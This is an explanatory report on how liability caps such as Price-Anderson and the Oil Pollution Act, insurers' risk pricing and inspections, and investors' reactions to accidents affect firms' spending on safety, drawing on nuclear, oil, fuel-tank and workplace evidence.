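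Regulators can also order the safety spending directly, whatever the firm is worth. Such orders still leave too many dangerous plants open, since a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm its plants still cause. Financially weak firms are also hard to regulate. Armitage describes a persistent concern that if a state pushes a struggling oil company too hard to plug its wells, the company will declare bankruptcy and leave the state with all of them.

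## What do legal caps on liability, such as Price-Anderson, do to safety?

In theory, a cap on liability weakens a firm's reason to prevent the accidents that would do the most harm. Nobody has measured how much any major cap reduces safety spending. The Price-Anderson Act, which caps what American reactor owners pay for an accident, is the most studied cap, but most of the research estimates how much it is worth to the owners. The Act also splits the cost of an accident equally among the country's large reactors, which probably weakens the incentive to prevent accidents more than the cap does.

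### The layers of Price-Anderson

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers could not cover a catastrophic reactor accident, and power companies and equipment makers would not enter the industry without a limit on their liability. At first the owner's insurance paid up to $60 million and the government paid the next $500 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the NRC, explains that Congress began replacing the government's share with charges on reactor owners in 1975. By 1982 there were enough reactors for these charges to replace all of it.

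The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures for an accident at a large reactor.

1. The owner's insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. If the harm is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the rest equally, up to $158.0 million per reactor. This adds about $15.0 billion.
3. If that may not be enough, a 5 percent surcharge raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion.
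4. Beyond $16.3 billion the owners owe nothing. Congress has promised to consider paying more, but the Act names no source of money.

No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the full charge would take about seven years to collect. After a large release of radiation, owners give up most of their legal defences, so victims need to prove only their losses and that the radiation caused them. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the largest test of the scheme so far, cost insurers $71 million. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, so new reactors can join until the end of 2065. Reactors already in it stay covered as long as they operate.

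Owners of small reactors face lower charges. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor, so its maximum charge is $165.9 million instead of almost $1 billion. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts pay no shared charge and buy at most $74 million of insurance. The government pays for any further harm up to a total of $560 million.

### What an accident costs the owner

The cap matters only when an accident causes more than $16.3 billion in harm. A stronger containment building that reduced the harm from $60 billion to $20 billion would save the owners nothing in liability. Arceneaux and colleagues accept that this creates some moral hazard, meaning firms take less care because someone else bears the loss.

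The shared charge also matters in smaller accidents. If an accident does $10 billion of harm, insurance pays $500 million and reactor owners split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company that owns only the damaged reactor pays 1 percent of the total, the same as any other company with one reactor. Every owner therefore has a stake in how the others run their plants, which gives the industry a reason to inspect its own members, but the owner at fault pays for little of the harm it does to the public.

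The cap does not limit the owner's loss of the plant itself. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what insurers paid in claims and legal costs. General Public Utilities, the owner, also arranged $412 million of credit to buy replacement electricity, and state regulators did not let it earn a return on the undamaged reactor at the site until October 1985. Insurance now covers part of such losses. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners must carry at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor.

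The table uses the refinery's accident curve from the first section to estimate roughly how these effects combine. On that curve, halving the loss a firm bears doubles the chance of an accident. The example is a hypothetical reactor accident that costs the owner $5 billion and does $50 billion of harm to the public. The estimate leaves out safety rules and insurance on the plant.

| Arrangement | Loss that reaches the owner | Chance of an accident, relative to the best level for society |
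|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, and the owner can pay | $55.0 billion | 1 |
| The owner alone pays up to a $16.3 billion cap | $21.3 billion | 2.6 times |
| Unlimited liability, but the owner is worth $10 billion | $10.0 billion | 5.5 times |
| Price-Anderson, for an owner of 20 reactors | $8.3 billion | 6.6 times |
| Price-Anderson, for an owner of one reactor | $5.2 billion | 10.6 times |
| No liability to the public | $5.0 billion | 11 times |

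For the owner of a single reactor, Price-Anderson is almost the same as having no liability, mostly because reactor owners share the cost. An owner who had to pay up to the same cap alone would have four times as much at stake.

Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, which proposes a similar scheme for AI developers, that a cap need not make firms less careful. Bankruptcy already limits what a firm can lose, so compulsory insurance and a cap well above what the firm could pay can together improve on ordinary liability. This holds if the firm must insure itself up to the whole cap at a price that reflects its own risk. Under Price-Anderson, reactor owners buy only the first $500 million of cover that way, and the remaining $15.8 billion costs a careful owner as much as a careless one.

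### Charging riskier reactors more

Price-Anderson could keep its cap and still reward safety if riskier reactors paid a larger share. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, tested this by modeling how soon a power company would install safety systems that the NRC required after Three Mile Island without setting a deadline. The systems cost $17 million at first, but half of that cost fell by 10 percent a year, so waiting saved money. Installing them cut the chance of an accident from 0.03 to 0.027 percent a year.

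With the $5 million charge per reactor that applied at the time, the company waited 3.81 years to install the systems. Raising the charge to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.58 years, but adding a 30 percent discount for installing them shortened it to 1.65 years.

The discount works better because it applies no matter which reactor has the accident. Installing the systems reduces the company's expected payment for its own accidents by about $2,000 a year (0.003 percent of $65 million). But with 100 reactors, the chance of an accident at one of them is about 3 percent a year, so a discount of $19.5 million is worth about $585,000 a year.

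These figures come from a simulation, and the size of the effect depends on the assumed costs and probabilities. Dubin and Rothwell also studied when companies installed one of the systems, a control-room display. Companies whose plants had more long shutdowns caused by faults and errors installed it sooner. That fits the model, but the NRC may also have put more pressure on those companies.

Congress considered varying the charges among owners and letting the other owners recover their payments from the one whose reactor failed. Bills containing these ideas failed in 1986, and owners still pay equal shares.

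### The dispute over the subsidy

The Act subsidizes owners even when the government pays no claims, because every year they save the cost of insuring the harm above the cap. Some defenders of the Act deny that it is a subsidy. In a 1985 debate, Senator James McClure pointed out that the government had never paid anything towards public liability claims. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), answers that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. The size of the owners' saving is still disputed.

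Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, produced the first formal estimate. The value of the cap is the harm that owners would expect to pay for each year if it did not exist. For a cap C, this is

∫ P(D > d) dd, for d from C upwards,

where P(D > d) is the yearly chance that an accident does more than d dollars of harm. Nobody has enough accidents to estimate that chance directly. Dubin and Rothwell instead assumed that it followed a standard statistical curve, the log-logistic, and used two pieces of information to fix the curve's shape. One was the premium that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover, and the other was the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss. They valued the cap at $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, when the limit was $560 million, and at $22 million after Congress raised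 the limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

In a comment on that article, *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The correction would reduce the estimate from $22 million per reactor per year to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million, or from $2.2 billion a year to between $220 million and $550 million for 100 reactors. *Capping environmental liability* (2000) treats Canada's nuclear cap as a subsidy in the same way.

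In 2002 Heyes called both estimates, including his own, unreliable at best. The method assumes that insurers know the true risk and price it correctly, but they are guessing too. Dubin and Rothwell had already noticed the problem in 1987. Premiums at the time implied that an average reactor had roughly a 0.9 percent chance of a serious release each year, at least thirty times the NRC's estimate. Either the insurance was very expensive to run or insurers thought reactors were far more dangerous than the regulator did.

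Arceneaux and colleagues instead used engineers' estimates. They collected the off-site economic cost and yearly probability of the worst accident that plant owners had modelled when applying to renew their licences. Multiplying the two gives the expected yearly harm.

| Reactor | Cost outside the site | Yearly chance | Expected harm per year | Part above today's $16.3 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
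| Fermi 2 | $56.8 billion | 1 in 139,000 | $409,000 | $292,000 |
| Waterford 3 | $29.7 billion | 1 in 532,000 | $56,000 | $25,000 |
| Indian Point 2 (now closed) | $42.2 billion | 1 in 1.5 million | $27,000 | $17,000 |
| Nine Mile Point 2 | $10.9 billion | 1 in 147,000 | $74,000 | nothing |

Even at Fermi, the figure is far below $2.2 million. It covers only one kind of accident and only economic costs, and it relies on the owners' probabilities. But if the estimates are close to the truth, the cap has little effect on safety. Making Fermi's owner pay the full $56.8 billion would raise its expected losses by at most $409,000 a year, so liability would never justify spending more than that each year to remove the risk. If the true probability is ten times higher, the limit rises to about $4.1 million a year.

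People who disagree about the subsidy therefore mostly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Critics who think the cap seriously weakens safety must believe owners' risk estimates are much too low. That is plausible, given the tenfold errors that HSE warns its inspectors to expect.

### Why nobody has measured the effect on safety

The effect of the Price-Anderson cap on safety is hard to measure because the cap has covered the whole American nuclear industry since 1957. When Congress changes it, the change applies to every large reactor at once, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. The 1988 increase came two years after the Chernobyl disaster, which had given owners and regulators other reasons to be more careful. Researchers might learn something by comparing companies that own many reactors with those that own one, because the shared charge after an accident costs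 large owners more, but large owners also differ in experience and finances. Disasters are also rare, and companies do not disclose their safety budgets.

The NRC also sets many of the precautions directly, so the cap may make little difference, as may the threat of lawsuits in any heavily regulated industry. Heyes doubts that regulators control everything, and cites testimony from a 1990s Canadian court case in which the City of Toronto and others challenged Canada's cap. Ralph Winter, an economist at the University of Toronto, testified that a memo from the power company Ontario Hydro showed that the company had discretion over safety even under regulation. Winter was confident that the cap made accidents more likely, but could not say whether the increase was 13 percent or 35 percent.

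The cap will matter more if the NRC relaxes its rules. The presidential order that led the agency to propose dropping ALARA also required it to overhaul the rest of its regulations by the end of 2026. Martucci (2026) reports in *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* that one resulting proposal would give owners more flexibility in staffing control rooms, change earthquake requirements and reduce reporting of non-emergency events. Less reporting would leave researchers with fewer minor incidents to study. The NRC says it can make these changes without compromising public safety. Patel (2026) describes another proposal, a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing, in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

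The contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites have even less at stake. The department pays all of their liability for an accident, up to a limit of $16.6 billion. In 1988 Congress added fines for contractors that break safety rules, and managers who knowingly break them can face criminal charges. The department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) concludes that the arrangement supports safe practices, but the department depends on these contractors and so has an interest in that conclusion.

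### The oil spill cap

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires the company responsible for an offshore well to pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill, but caps its liability for other damages, such as lost fishing income. The cap was $75 million in April 2010, when BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. It has since risen to about $168 million. The cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or if breaking a federal safety rule caused the spill.

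BP gave up the cap within weeks, and in 2014 a federal judge found the company grossly negligent. BP put its total cost at about $65 billion, more than 800 times the cap, although much of that was for cleanup and penalties that the cap did not cover. A smaller driller would have gone bankrupt long before paying that much.

Firms lose this cap if they are careless, so it works rather like a negligence rule. Suppose the same refinery would owe the public at most $75 million if it spent the required $13.9 million a year on safety, but the full $1.4 billion if it spent less. Its total cost would be about $17.2 million a year if it complied and at least $23.9 million if it didn't, so the cap wouldn't change its safety spending. This depends on the rules covering the precautions that matter, and on the firm having enough money to fear unlimited liability.

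No study appears to have separated the effect of the liability cap for offshore wells on blowouts or spills from the effects of other changes. Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after 1990, but the Oil Pollution Act of that year, which set the cap, also raised tanker owners' liability and made them switch to double-hulled ships. After Deepwater Horizon, some members of Congress tried to raise the cap to $10 billion, which would have been a useful test, but the bill failed.

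### Nuclear liability in other countries

Most countries with nuclear power follow treaties that grew out of the American system. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the plant's operator alone responsible for an accident, however careful it was, and allow countries to limit how much it pays and for how long. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which came into force in 2015, adds a fund to which all members contribute, but the fund would provide only about $57 million for an accident in the United States. Arceneaux and colleagues found no other country whose scheme makes as much private money available as the American one.

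Germany, Japan and Switzerland do not cap liability, but they require operators to have insurance or other guarantees for only a limited amount. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $200 billion of damage, far more than the plant's owner, TEPCO, could pay. The Japanese government supported the company with bonds worth about $60 billion, on the condition that TEPCO set no upper limit on compensation. Unlimited liability did not prevent that accident, but one accident is not enough to tell whether it made Japanese plants safer than they would have been with a cap.

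The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists the amounts available for compensation in each country. No study appears to have used the differences between countries to test how liability caps affect safety. This would be hard to do because the countries also differ in their regulators and reactor designs.

There is better evidence that liability affects whether companies build reactors at all. A $40 billion plan to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama with Japanese money has stalled because Japan's lenders fear they could be liable for a meltdown in the US, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. American officials had told the lenders they would not be liable, but had not put it in writing. A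 cap that reassures investors increases the number of reactors, and so the total risk, even if each reactor is as safe as before.

### Airline passengers

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited what an airline owed for a passenger's death on an international flight to about $8,300. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which has largely replaced it, an airline must pay proven losses up to roughly $210,000 per passenger regardless of fault, and any losses above that unless it can prove that it was not negligent. A negligent airline's liability is therefore no longer capped.

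Flying became much safer as the limits on airlines' liability for international flights loosened, but aircraft, training and regulation also improved, and no study appears to have isolated the effect of the limits. Comparing these flights with domestic flights in the United States, which never had such a cap, is of little help. Airlines often use the same aircraft, mechanics and pilots on both, so they could hardly have taken less care on the capped flights alone.

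## Do insurers make firms safer?

Insurers make firms safer when they can tell careful firms from careless ones and then charge the careful ones less, inspect the careless ones more or refuse to cover them. The strongest evidence comes from Michigan, where fuel tanks leaked less after private insurance replaced a state fund that charged every owner the same. Insurers know much less about the risk of rare disasters, and the evidence that insurers prevent such disasters consists mostly of accounts from the nuclear industry.

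### How insurance changes the firm's calculation

Full insurance creates moral hazard because the firm loses nothing when an accident happens. An insurer can offset this by charging a premium that depends on the firm's own risk.

Suppose the imaginary refinery insures the whole $2 billion that a disaster would cost, including its own plant. If the premium is the same whatever the firm does, the firm spends nothing on safety. If the premium falls by a dollar for every dollar by which the firm cuts its expected losses, it spends $13.9 million a year, the best amount for society. Real premiums are somewhere in between. If s is the share of any change in expected losses that the insurer passes on to the firm, the firm minimizes

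x + s × p(x) × H,

where x is its safety spending, p(x) the yearly chance of a disaster and H the total harm. With s at one half, it spends $6.9 million.

Without insurance, the firm would consider only what it could lose itself, so insurance raises safety spending only if s × H exceeds that amount.

| What the firm could lose without insurance | Yearly safety spending without insurance | Share of its risk the premium must reflect before insurance raises spending |
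|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $1.8 million | More than 30% |
| $1 billion | $6.9 million | More than 50% |
| $1.5 billion | $11.0 million | More than 75% |
| $2 billion | $13.9 million | Insurance cannot raise it |

If a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, insurance can make it safer even when premiums only roughly reflect its risk. If the firm could pay, insurance can at best leave its safety spending unchanged, unless the insurer knows something the firm doesn't.

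Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory. Insurance can help most where something already distorts a firm's choices, such as a lack of assets, overconfidence, or an expectation of government rescue. A manager who ignores a 1-in-200 chance of disaster still has to pay the premium every year. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

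### Inspecting, refusing and advising

An insurer must know a firm's risk to price it, so some insurers send inspectors. In the 1850s American steam boilers exploded almost once every four days, and many owners treated explosions as unavoidable, according to the company history of HSB, which began as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its future founders belonged to a discussion club that proposed selling insurance and inspection together. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that in one February in the company's early years, its inspectors examined 332 boilers, 84 of them from the inside, and tested another 18 with water pressure.

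Boilers can be inspected without being insured. In 1855, steam users in Manchester set up an inspection association that did not at first pay for explosions. But an inspector has a stronger reason to find cracks if his employer pays for explosions. Neither account compares insured boilers with uninsured ones, and boiler design also improved, so it is unclear how many explosions the insurers prevented.

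Marine insurers mostly rely on classification societies such as Lloyd's Register, which publish rules for hulls and machinery and send surveyors to check each ship. A ship that fails its survey can lose its class, and its insurance normally ends too. Refusing to insure a dangerous ship can stop it from trading, whereas raising the premium might not, because the owner could pay it. But shipowners choose and pay the classification society, so a strict society may lose customers to a lenient one.

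A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the liability cover that US reactor owners must carry. Its engineers regularly inspect plants and send owners their reports and recommendations, as Trout described in the earlier article on nuclear liability. A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual owned by its customers. It requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry inspects itself. When one power company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. INPO's influence came partly from the regulator, so the case is weak evidence of what insurers could do alone.

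### Michigan closes its fuel-tank fund

Old steel fuel tanks rust underground, and the petrol that escapes can contaminate drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency began requiring tank owners, mostly petrol stations, to show that they could pay for leaks, either with at least $1 million of insurance or through a state fund that offered similar cover. Stations complained that private insurance was scarce and expensive, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created funds, paid for mainly by a fuel tax. Owners typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its age.

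By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared tank leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

Private insurers used risk-based pricing, setting each firm's premium according to its own expected losses. In 2004 one large insurer charged $1,850 a year for single-walled tanks over 35 years old and $185 for new double-walled ones. A past leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent. In 1997 one insurer refused to cover the oldest type of unprotected steel tank. Yin and colleagues show how these prices could lead the owner of a station with three 25-year-old tanks to replace them.

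1. Each old tank costs $1,380 a year to insure, and a new one costs $284.
2. Replacing all three this year instead of next year saves 3 × $1,096, or about $3,300, in premiums.
3. Replacing them a year early costs the owner about $2,700, mainly interest on a $100,000 project.
4. The owner therefore gains about $600 by not waiting.

Owners save nothing on premiums under a state fund, so they are better off waiting. The private premiums also made a better tank worth buying. A double wall cost about $2,600 to $3,000 extra but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in today's money.

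| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's annual leak rate fell by 1.53 percentage points more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Across roughly 26,000 sites, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At $125,000 per cleanup, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs.

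Stations closed at about the same rate in both states, but those that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak, which accounts for about half of the gap. The other half came from stations that stayed open throughout. After the change, their average number of tanks over 20 years old stayed the same in Michigan but rose by 31 percent in Illinois. Yin and colleagues infer that Michigan's owners replaced or removed old tanks sooner, but they had no records of what owners bought or how much they spent.

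Privately insured owners might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but they risked being caught and fined $11,000 a day for failing to report them. State rules required an inspection for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank, and buyers of a site would usually test the soil.

A more serious doubt is how far leaks in Michigan would have fallen anyway. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by 46 percent, as Illinois's did, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. Private insurance would then explain only the remaining drop to 2.56, or about 2,000 fewer leaks over eight years. Owners also had a reason to find and report old leaks while the fund would still pay, which would have lowered the later figures. The study's margins of error allow for mistakes in the records but not for other changes that affected only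 one state. Nine more states had closed their funds by 2007, and Yin and colleagues called for researchers to repeat the test there.

### Workers' compensation and past claims

Under experience rating, insurers adjust an employer's workers' compensation premium to its own past claims. In simplified form,

premium = standard premium × [Z × (actual claims ÷ expected claims) + (1 − Z)].

The standard premium is what an average firm with the same payroll in the same industry would pay. Z is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the insurer gives the firm's own record. It is larger for big firms because chance has less influence on their totals. Claims usually count for three years.

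Suppose a firm's claims are 50 percent above the expected amount. Its premium rises by 5 percent if Z is 0.1, as it might be for a small firm, and by 40 percent if Z is 0.8, as it might be for a large one. When premiums match expected claims overall, Z is also roughly the share of each extra dollar of claims that the firm eventually pays, so the small firm pays about 10 cents and the large one about 80 cents. Real formulas usually give less weight to the most expensive part of a single claim, since one very costly accident may be bad luck. Experience rating therefore rewards firms mainly for preventing frequent injuries.

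The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue, writing for the Cato Institute, cite some direct evidence that experience rating has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms, as the formula would predict. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (Tompa and colleagues, 2007) found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries. There were few studies, and most used crude measures of how strongly premiums depended on a firm's record or relied on natural experiments.

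Part of the measured improvement may not be real. A large firm with Z at 0.8 saves about $8,000 when it prevents a $10,000 claim, but it saves the same amount if it persuades an injured worker not to claim, which costs almost nothing compared with a new machine guard. Employers adjust their records when they have a reason to, as Ruser and Smith found for the years when OSHA inspectors cut short their visits to sites with low recorded injury rates. Deaths are much harder to hide, so Viscusi's observation that job deaths vary with states' workers' compensation systems is better evidence that firms also prevent real harm.

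State limits on insurance prices can also affect safety. In *Rate Regulation, Safety Incentives, and Loss Growth in Workers' Compensation Insurance*, Harrington and Danzon (2000) studied 24 states from 1984 to 1990, when claims were growing quickly and regulators often refused insurers the price increases they asked for. Losses grew faster after regulators restricted prices, which fits the idea that firms take less care when premiums no longer cover the cost of injuries. However, regulators tended to step in where losses were already rising, so some of that growth might have continued anyway.

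Some economists, including Kniesner and Leeth (1991), wanted insurance to take over much of OSHA's work. They argued that the agency should research hazards instead of setting mandatory standards, inspecting and fining, and that workers' compensation should be more fully experience-rated. The evidence since then gives little support for this proposal. Tompa and colleagues found strong evidence that fines and citations reduce injuries at the firms that receive them, and weaker evidence for experience rating. Later studies, which used inspections assigned by lottery, also found that inspections reduce injuries. Full experience rating would suit small firms badly, since one unlucky accident could multiply a careful employer's premium.

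### Are insurers private regulators?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers often know more about risk than a government agency does and have better reasons to use that knowledge, because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, while an agency doesn't pay for the harm caused by a bad rule. An insurer can also offer a discount for a safety measure and let each firm decide whether the measure is worth its cost, whereas a regulator must either require it or not. Insurers also coach their customers. Pollution insurers, for instance, send engineers to see how landfill operators build their sites and dispose of waste.

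Two other law professors, Abraham and Schwarcz, think that insurers seldom reduce harm below what it would be without insurance. In their view, discounts and inspections mostly limit the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout reports that they and other sceptics also fault insurers for charging too little for risk to win customers, failing to cooperate with one another, and sometimes helping firms avoid liability through box-ticking or hiding information. An insurer that pays for safety research also can't stop its competitors from using the results.

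The Michigan study doesn't settle this disagreement, because it compared private insurance with a state fund that charged everyone the same price, not with having no insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz could accept every number in it, since moral hazard is worst under a flat-price fund. Still, many stations were small businesses, and a large leak could cost more than all the profit a station would ever make. Without insurance, such owners would have been judgment-proof, and the table above suggests that even crudely priced insurance would have made them more careful than no insurance.

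Both sides agree that insurers do better in some markets than in others. Four features of a market seem to matter.

| | Fuel tanks | Injuries at large firms | Cyberattacks | Reactor disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often losses happen | Thousands of leaks a year | Very often | Often, but many victims keep quiet | Almost never |
| What insurers can learn cheaply | Age and type of tank | Past claims | Answers to a questionnaire | Very little |
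| Insurers' control over the terms | Wide | Narrow, because the law sets workers' benefits | Wide | Narrow, because owners give up most legal defences |
| Competition between insurers | Several sellers | Usually many | Strong | One pool for liability |

Cyber insurance has done disappointingly little to make firms safer, even though insurers have wide control over its terms. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that insurers assess customers' defences mainly with long questionnaires, which often miss whether security has been set up properly. They then set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a firm that improves its security often pays no less. Better assessments exist, but insurers fear losing customers who find them intrusive. The lawyers insurers provide after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which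 defences failed, since the record could be used in a lawsuit. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware claims that insurers had not foreseen led them to double or triple many premiums.

Competition among insurers can therefore either encourage or discourage loss prevention. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect it to reward an insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent losses, because that insurer can charge less. This is plausible for fuel tanks, whose age and material an insurer can learn from a form. Where checking a customer properly is slow and intrusive, competition is more likely to reward the insurer that asks fewer questions.

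Control over terms matters because an insurer's strongest threat is to refuse payment. Commercial tank insurers can cancel the policy of an owner who conceals an earlier leak. Michigan's neighbouring states formally had a similar power, but according to a federal official quoted by Yin and colleagues, state funds did not necessarily use it, partly because refusing to pay would leave the pollution in the ground. Any government that makes insurance compulsory to protect victims faces the same problem, because refusing a careless firm's claim can leave the firm's victims uncompensated.

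### Insuring against catastrophes

Experience rating is almost useless for rare disasters. Suppose half of all refineries are careful, with a 0.5 percent yearly chance of disaster, and half are careless, with a 1.7 percent chance. An insurer that knows nothing else about a refinery gives it a 50 percent chance of being careful. After ten years without a disaster, that chance rises only to 53 percent, so a clean record should earn the refinery almost no discount.

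The insurer has to look inside the plant instead. Nuclear insurers have engineers model how an accident could happen and then inspect the equipment and procedures the model depends on. This is slow and expensive, and the result is less certain than the price of covering a tank.

Insurers may also have too little at stake to pay for safety inspections. Suppose an inspector's advice would halve the yearly chance of an accident at one reactor from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the accident would cause $50 billion of harm, the advice is worth $2.5 million a year to society. The liability insurer pays only the first $500 million, so the advice saves it an average of $25,000 a year. An insurer that also covers the owner's plant has more to lose, but its loss would still be small compared with the harm to the public.

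Trout nevertheless thinks that insurers can improve safety most by helping to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders, because liability and customers put the least pressure on firms to prevent these. Several of the sceptics' objections are also weaker under the right conditions. When insurers have to pool their money to offer enough cover, they no longer compete, so none of them loses customers by inspecting thoroughly or can copy a competitor's research. When cover is compulsory, firms can't avoid a strict insurer by going uninsured. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, and expects one to appear only if the government requires the insurance.

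A mutual insurer's members pay for one another's accidents, which gives them a reason to watch one another. But they also own the insurer and want low premiums. The nuclear industry seems to have kept the desire for low premiums in check, but its members have other reasons to watch one another, since they share the cost of public claims through the Price-Anderson pool and fear that one bad accident could turn the public against every reactor. The NRC also inspects the plants, so nobody can tell how safe the insurers alone would have made them.

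## Do investors, customers and workers punish unsafe firms?

A company's share price usually falls after a serious accident, but the average fall is small and mostly reflects bills the firm will have to pay anyway. Customers rarely leave, even in aviation, where their own lives are at risk. Workers demand higher pay for dangers they know about, but these seldom include rare disasters. The best evidence that pressure from investors makes firms safer comes from American mines, where injuries fell after Congress required publicly traded mine owners to include safety records in their financial reports.

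### Reputation and the bill for an accident

An accident costs a firm its damaged plant, lost output, cleanup, fines and compensation, less whatever insurers pay. Reputational loss is any further fall in the firm's value, for example because customers leave or lenders charge more:

reputational loss = fall in market value − uninsured cost of the accident.

Suppose the imaginary refinery belongs to a company worth $20 billion, whose shares fall by 4 percent, or $800 million, after a disaster. The lost plant and output account for $600 million, so the reputational loss is $200 million. A company that expected this would spend $4.7 million a year on safety instead of $1.8 million. If the shares fell by 3 percent, the company would lose only the $600 million it already expected to lose, so it would still spend $1.8 million.

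Researchers can estimate a firm's reputational loss by subtracting the cost of an accident from the fall in the firm's market value, but they often have to do so before the full cost is known. Brown, Corbet and colleagues, in *Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market contagion?*, cite an estimate by Lee and Garza-Gomez that BP lost $104.8 billion in market value after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and that the loss had shrunk to $68.2 billion by the time BP permanently sealed the well. BP's 2010 accounts put the cost at $40.9 billion, which suggests a reputational loss of about $27 billion. BP later put the total cost at about $65 billion, which reduces the estimated reputational loss to about $3 billion. The true loss is probably somewhat higher, because BP could deduct some of the cost from its taxes.

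### How far share prices fall

The best-known figures on investors' reactions come from *How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010), which covers 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries worldwide from 1990 to 2005. A quarter of the explosions released toxic substances, and half killed or seriously injured someone. The owners' shares fell by an average of 1.3 percent over the two days after the accident. Each casualty was associated with a $164 million loss in market value, and a toxic release with a $1 billion loss.

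If investors cut a firm's value by $164 million per casualty, the penalty would be about 18 times the NRC's $9.0 million value of a statistical life. That rate can't hold for large accidents, since it would have cost BP over $30 billion for the more than 185 people killed or injured at Texas City. Van Gulijk and Ale report in *Bankruptcy by catastrophes for major multi-nationals* that BP's shares fell from $63 to $59, a loss of about $6 billion for a company they valued at roughly $100 billion. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed at least 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the company lost about $1.8 billion in value, or less than $1 million per death. A firm's value can't fall below zero, so the loss per casualty has to shrink as the toll rises.

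The sample of 64 explosions also leaves out most of those that happened. Laguna (2009), in *Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Outcomes*, reports that a search of English-language newspapers found about 200. Two-thirds of the plants belonged to owners without traded shares, such as state companies and operators of illegal factories, so investors couldn't punish them by selling.

Laguna used the same accidents to test whether press coverage adds to the loss. Serious accidents get more coverage, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the coverage with the effect of the damage. Laguna therefore relied on explosions getting less coverage during an election or the Olympics than in a quiet week. Heavier coverage went with smaller losses in the first two days, but with lower returns over the next six months. If this is right, studies of the first few days miss part of the reputational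 loss. However, the sample is small, and many other things affect share prices over six months.

*Market Reaction to Environmental Disasters* (Cherkasova and Zakharova, 2024) found an even weaker reaction to 80 accidents at 32 oil, chemical, mining and energy companies from 2000 to 2020. The study left out small oil spills and spills that were not the company's fault, which should have made any punishment easier to see. Shares fell by an average of 0.8 percent from the day of the accident to the tenth trading day after it, but individual results varied so widely, from a 32 percent fall to a 30 percent rise, that the true average could easily be zero. Investors did not react more strongly in later years, even after the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

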